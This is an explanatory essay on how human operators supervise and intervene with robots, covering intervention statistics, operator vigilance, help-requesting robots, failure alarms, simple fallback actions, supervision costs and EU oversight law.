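If a robot gets into trouble ten times an hour, and the operator notices 90% of these cases and steps in for 80% of those, the log shows 7.2 interventions an hour. That figure would halve if the robot got into trouble only five times an hour, but also if the operator noticed only 45% of the cases or stepped in for only 40% of those noticed.

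*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the operator matters by having all 27 participants watch identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. They could help once per tunnel, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, who waited until the robot was closer to getting stuck. One experienced participant thought afterwards that the robot might have recovered on its own if they had waited longer. A team that replaced its novices with experts would therefore see later interventions, and probably fewer, with the same robot.

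Intervention rates can also fall when human drivers become more skilled. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions on which a safety driver had to step in because of a remote driver's performance. These interventions became significantly less common as the remote drivers gained experience, which reflected a real improvement in their driving.

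Interventions per robot may also fall only because operators see less of each robot, for example if a company goes from two robots per operator to ten just as it installs a new policy. The log alone isn't enough to identify the cause, but other records can help.

| Why interventions fall | Failures that nobody stops | Timing of takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gets into less trouble | Fall | Unchanged |
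| The operator pays less attention | Rise | Later, and some never happen |
| The operator chooses to wait longer | Rise only where the robot can't recover alone | Later, but still before serious harm |

Where mistakes are harmless, as when a robot handles shirts rather than hot oil, a company could also test the operator's judgement. The software would leave the robot in control on a random tenth of the occasions when the operator tries to step in. If the robot usually recovered, the operator was stepping in too readily, and a later fall in interventions might just mean that the operator's judgement had improved.

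### Why oversight may weaken as robots improve

Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that better automation can make the supervisor's job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where a machine handled normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong.

A robot that packs 150 orders an hour and fails on one in 10,000 needs help about once every 67 hours. An operator watching only that robot would step in less than once in a 40-hour week. With 50 such robots, the same operator would step in about every 80 minutes, which keeps them in practice but leaves about 2% of their attention for each robot.

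Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may perform like a beginner when taking over. Takeovers also happen when something unusual has occurred, which requires more skill than ordinary control. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Robot companies could face the same problem. Some of today's operators have spent long periods controlling robot arms to record demonstrations, but someone hired later to watch a mostly autonomous fleet may never have done so.

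Operators also need time to understand a situation. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote operator who has just connected to a robot may have only seconds to do this.

The remaining interventions may also be harder, because training removes the common, easy failures first. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model rather than a person supervised a robot policy from Xiaomi and stepped in when, for example, the robot dropped an object or moved unsafely. The policy alone failed in 85 scenes, and supervision rescued 37 of them. In 46 of the other 48, the supervisor noticed the problem and intervened, but the corrective grasp, the retry or the return of control then failed. A person might have rescued more of these scenes, but would have had to start from the same awkward positions.

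Attention is a further problem. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 volunteers monitor a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge each significant change it made. The volunteers reacted more slowly when changes came less often, although the longest gap was only 92 seconds. An operator who gets one call in an eight-hour shift may wait about 300 times as long, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a warehouse. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* found that 43.8% of the driverless-taxi test operators surveyed felt bored and tired after an hour.

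People may also relax after a single success. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked software agents' work, which sometimes contained hidden defects. Right after seeing an agent fail visibly, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the agents weren't robots. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, so it would be hard to spot the lapse by asking them.

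A faster robot also leaves operators less time to react. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their automatic steering couldn't handle. On average, one car warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to react to such a warning. Tabletop robots can create the same problem. If an arm is pushing a glass at 20 centimetres a second towards an edge 30 centimetres away, the operator has 1.5 seconds to intervene. Training that doubles the robot's speed would halve that time.

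*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that found this trade-off more generally. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and worse at returning to manual control. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

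A robot and its operator can be as safe together under weaker oversight if the robot fails less often. Suppose a robot fails 100 times in 100,000 attempts and its operator catches 90 of the failures, so 10 get through. If a new policy fails only 10 times in as many attempts, the operator could miss every failure and still only 10 would get through. The danger is greatest when the robot improves slowly, or when the remaining failures do more damage than those training removed.

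Bainbridge recommends that operators practice, either on a simulator or by taking manual control for a short period each shift. She thinks the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, might need the most investment in operator training. A robot company could recover some of the cost, because the operators' practice would also produce demonstrations. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it.

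### Robots that call for help

Robots can also notice some problems themselves and call a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, proposed KnowNo, an early version of this for robots that plan with language models. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model proposes several next steps and gives each a confidence score.

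Such scores can be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them on example situations where the right step is known. Suppose there are 400 examples and the robot should succeed 90% of the time. In essence, KnowNo sets a cut-off that the right step passed in at least 361 of them. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that passes. If the cut-off is 0.3 and the scores are 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.40 for the metal one, both pass and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85 and the metal one 0.10, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot goes ahead.

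The method gives a statistical guarantee that the robot reaches the chosen success rate, and in experiments it needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives. But the guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that new situations resemble the examples, so it may not hold in another kitchen. It also covers only the choice of step, so a robot that picks the right bowl can still drop it. The 10% failure rate that the guarantee allows includes cases where only a wrong option passes the cut-off, and the robot then makes the mistake without asking for help.

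More recent work also estimates whether help would be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot on records of past missions to predict how much progress it would make alone and with a person's help. It learned to call mostly when it predicted little progress alone, and more often when it predicted a lot of progress with help. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking photographs of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order.

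| | No alerts | Alerts from fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts interrupted people less often and made each interruption more useful. But people who get ten or more alerts in ten minutes have no time for their attention to lapse, so the study can't show whether they would respond as well to one alert a day. Most participants were also novices supervising a single robot.

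The learned rule isn't quite enough for oversight, because it rewards calls that lead to more exploration and so discourages calling when a person probably couldn't help the robot make progress. This saves time when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but a supervisor would still want to know about a robot that is in danger or endangering someone else.

Other systems predict failure from the policy's internal signals, its movements or its uncertainty. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, built a simple one for π0.5 on four simulated tasks. It raised an alarm if the robot was running late and had almost stopped moving. In 400 test runs, it flagged all 208 failures but also raised an alarm in 18% of the successful runs.

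False alarms, like an automatic judge's wrong verdicts, matter more as the robot improves. If the robot failed once in 1,000 attempts and the false-alarm rate stayed at 18%, the operator would get about 180 false alarms for each real one. A more reliable robot would probably stall less often, so the rate should fall, but it would have to fall more than a hundredfold for most alarms to be real. Sheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize false alarms. It worked fairly well on two of the tasks but did no better than guessing on a task other than the one it was trained on. A generalist robot may therefore need a new alarm filter for each task, just as its policy may need new corrections.

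According to *Attune* (2026), operators of delivery robots either watch camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts, and badly designed screens can direct their attention to the wrong place. Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm stopped working.

### Simple fallback actions

If an operator may be too slow, the robot can take a safe action on its own. Sheng and colleagues tested how complicated this fallback needs to be. When the alarm went off, a small network controlled the arm for 40 steps, then returned control to the unchanged VLA. They trained the network on rescues by a planning program with full access to the simulator.

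The experiment included 3,888 pairs of attempts. Both attempts in a pair started from the same scene, one with the corrector and one without. As a placebo, the VLA also ran again on each scene without the corrector, because its movements vary randomly from one run to the next.

| Task | Success of the VLA alone | Change with the corrector (points) | Failures that succeeded on a plain re-run | Failures that succeeded with the corrector |
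|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 | 43.2% | 63.5% |
| Rotating a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Placing an object to the left of another | 38.3% | +2.3 | 20.8% | 22.5% |
| Placing an object to the right of another | 34.0% | −0.8 | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Only the gain on the hammer task was clearly larger than chance, and even there about two-thirds of the apparent rescues would probably have happened anyway. Sheng and colleagues calculate the net gain by subtracting the successes spoiled from the failures rescued. The corrector rescued 63.5% of the failures and spoiled 29.1% of the successes, for a gain of 0.46 × 0.635 − 0.54 × 0.291, or 13.5 points. The placebo, a plain re-run, rescued 43.2% and spoiled 36.8%, for a gain of zero. A company that counts every success after an intervention as a rescue leaves out this comparison, and many of its operators'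 rescues may also have been unnecessary.

Sheng and colleagues also compared the corrector with a much simpler rule and couldn't detect a difference, though they don't claim the two are equally good. Under the simpler rule, the software waited until a fixed time, moved the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier, and returned control to the VLA. This raised success on the hammer task by 15.3 points, but on one of the placing tasks the retreat spoiled more successes than a plain re-run did. The researchers warn that a badly timed retreat could cause a collision on a real robot, and none of these tests used real robots.

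Pausing the arm raised success on the hammer task by less than two points, but the purpose of a pause in oversight is to prevent damage and give a person time to respond. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. When a failure unfolds within seconds and the process can't simply stop, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process.

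A robot can safely stop moving partway through folding a shirt, but if it is holding a pan over a flame, it would need a way to lift the pan off the heat. Slowing down also gives the operator more time to react. If the arm pushing the glass slowed to 10 centimetres a second whenever its alarm went off, the operator would have 3 seconds instead of 1.5. Three seconds is slightly more than the average driver's reaction time.

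### When the robot is better than its operator

In one of the four simulated tunnels, the robot explored more alone than with human help. Novices' help made no significant difference overall, yet they rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced participants. Perfect information doesn't guarantee that intervening helps either. When Sheng and colleagues let the planning program with full access to the simulator take over at every alarm on the hammer task, success fell by about 15 points, although they didn't save the paired results and treat the drop only as a sign of the effect's direction.

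An operator who is worse than the robot on average can still help by stepping in at the right moments. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts. In 20 of them it gets into trouble and has a 30% chance of success, while the operator would have an 80% chance. Taking over in those 20 adds ten successes on average. But if the operator also takes over in 400 attempts that were going well, where the robot would succeed 99.5% of the time and the operator 97%, those takeovers lose ten successes on average and cancel the gain.

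A correction in one of the 400 attempts is also poor training data. RECAP treats all corrections as good actions, so it would teach the robot to imitate someone worse at the job. Once the robot is better than the person correcting it, training has to score human actions as critically as it scores the robot's, which *ROVE* does. Corrections are then worth keeping mainly for situations where the robot still fails.

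Bainbridge saw a deeper problem with supervising such a machine. If a company installs it because it makes better decisions than a person, she asks, how can that person tell which decisions to accept? She calls this "an impossible task" and thinks a supervisor can at most judge whether the decisions are acceptable in general.

This is less of a problem for many robot jobs, because people can judge the result, such as whether a shirt is neatly folded, without being able to match the robot's movements. Judging is harder when faults show up later, as when a connector works loose after a year, because neither the operator nor an automatic judge can tell at the time whether the job was done well. The operator also can't easily tell whether an intervention helped, because they don't see what would have happened without it. Sheng and colleagues recommend running a few hundred paired attempts, with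 and without intervention, before using any automatic correction. A similar comparison would show what a human operator adds.

### Whether supervision should be permanent

Erik Nieves of Plus One Robotics argues that human supervision is permanent because customers have to trust the robot and someone has to answer for what it does. Plus One sells robots that people supervise, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but his reasons don't depend on how skilled the robot is. Bainbridge also expected people to stay involved, partly because the public won't accept high-risk systems with no human component.

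The opposing view is that supervision should decrease as measured reliability improves. Lifts once had attendants, but passengers now ride without them because lifts have automatic brakes, regular inspections and an emergency phone. The owner or manufacturer can still be accountable for a machine that nobody is watching. Holding an operator accountable can even be unfair if they had only half a second to react.

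Which view is right for a particular robot may depend on what its failures cost. In an invented example, one operator at $30 an hour covers 27 robots, so supervision costs about $1.10 per robot-hour. A packing robot that handles 150 orders an hour and fails once in 10,000 has 0.015 failures an hour. If each failure costs $20 and the operator catches half of them, supervision saves about 15 cents an hour, which is less than it costs. A cooking robot with the same failure rate makes 20 attempts an hour, but each failure could cause a burn that costs $50,000. Catching half of those failures could save $50 an hour, enough to pay for an operator who watches only that robot. The dollar cost of a burn doesn't include all of the harm, however.

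Reliability can justify removing a robot's supervisor only after a company has measured it over enough attempts. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A packing robot makes that many in 200 hours, and the cooking robot in 1,500. The count restarts with each new policy, so a company that updates its robots every month may never collect enough attempts from the cooking robot.

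In Jiang and colleagues' study of learned alerts, the robot explored more and people had less work, but their trust in it didn't change significantly. Improving supervision or the robots themselves may therefore not be enough to win over customers.

### What EU law asks of supervisors

European law partly supports Nieves's position, because it requires human oversight of some machines regardless of how well they perform. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, avoid relying on it too much, and override it or bring it to a safe stop. A separate article requires organizations that use such a system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and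 authority. The oversight duty doesn't include correcting the system for training, and the Act doesn't set a number of machines per supervisor.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The law's classification of a particular robot determines whether the rules apply to it and from when.

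The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires robots that move around by themselves to have a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance and alerts them to dangerous situations. Through this function, the supervisor may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The supervisor cannot use the function to drive the robot through its task and show it the right movements. The regulation also requires that people can always correct a machine with self-evolving behaviour, but the purpose of this requirement is to keep the machine safe.

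Both laws rely on a supervisor who can intervene when needed. The AI Act requires training for that supervisor but doesn't specify how often they should practise taking over. Bainbridge expected such practice to become more important as takeovers became rarer.
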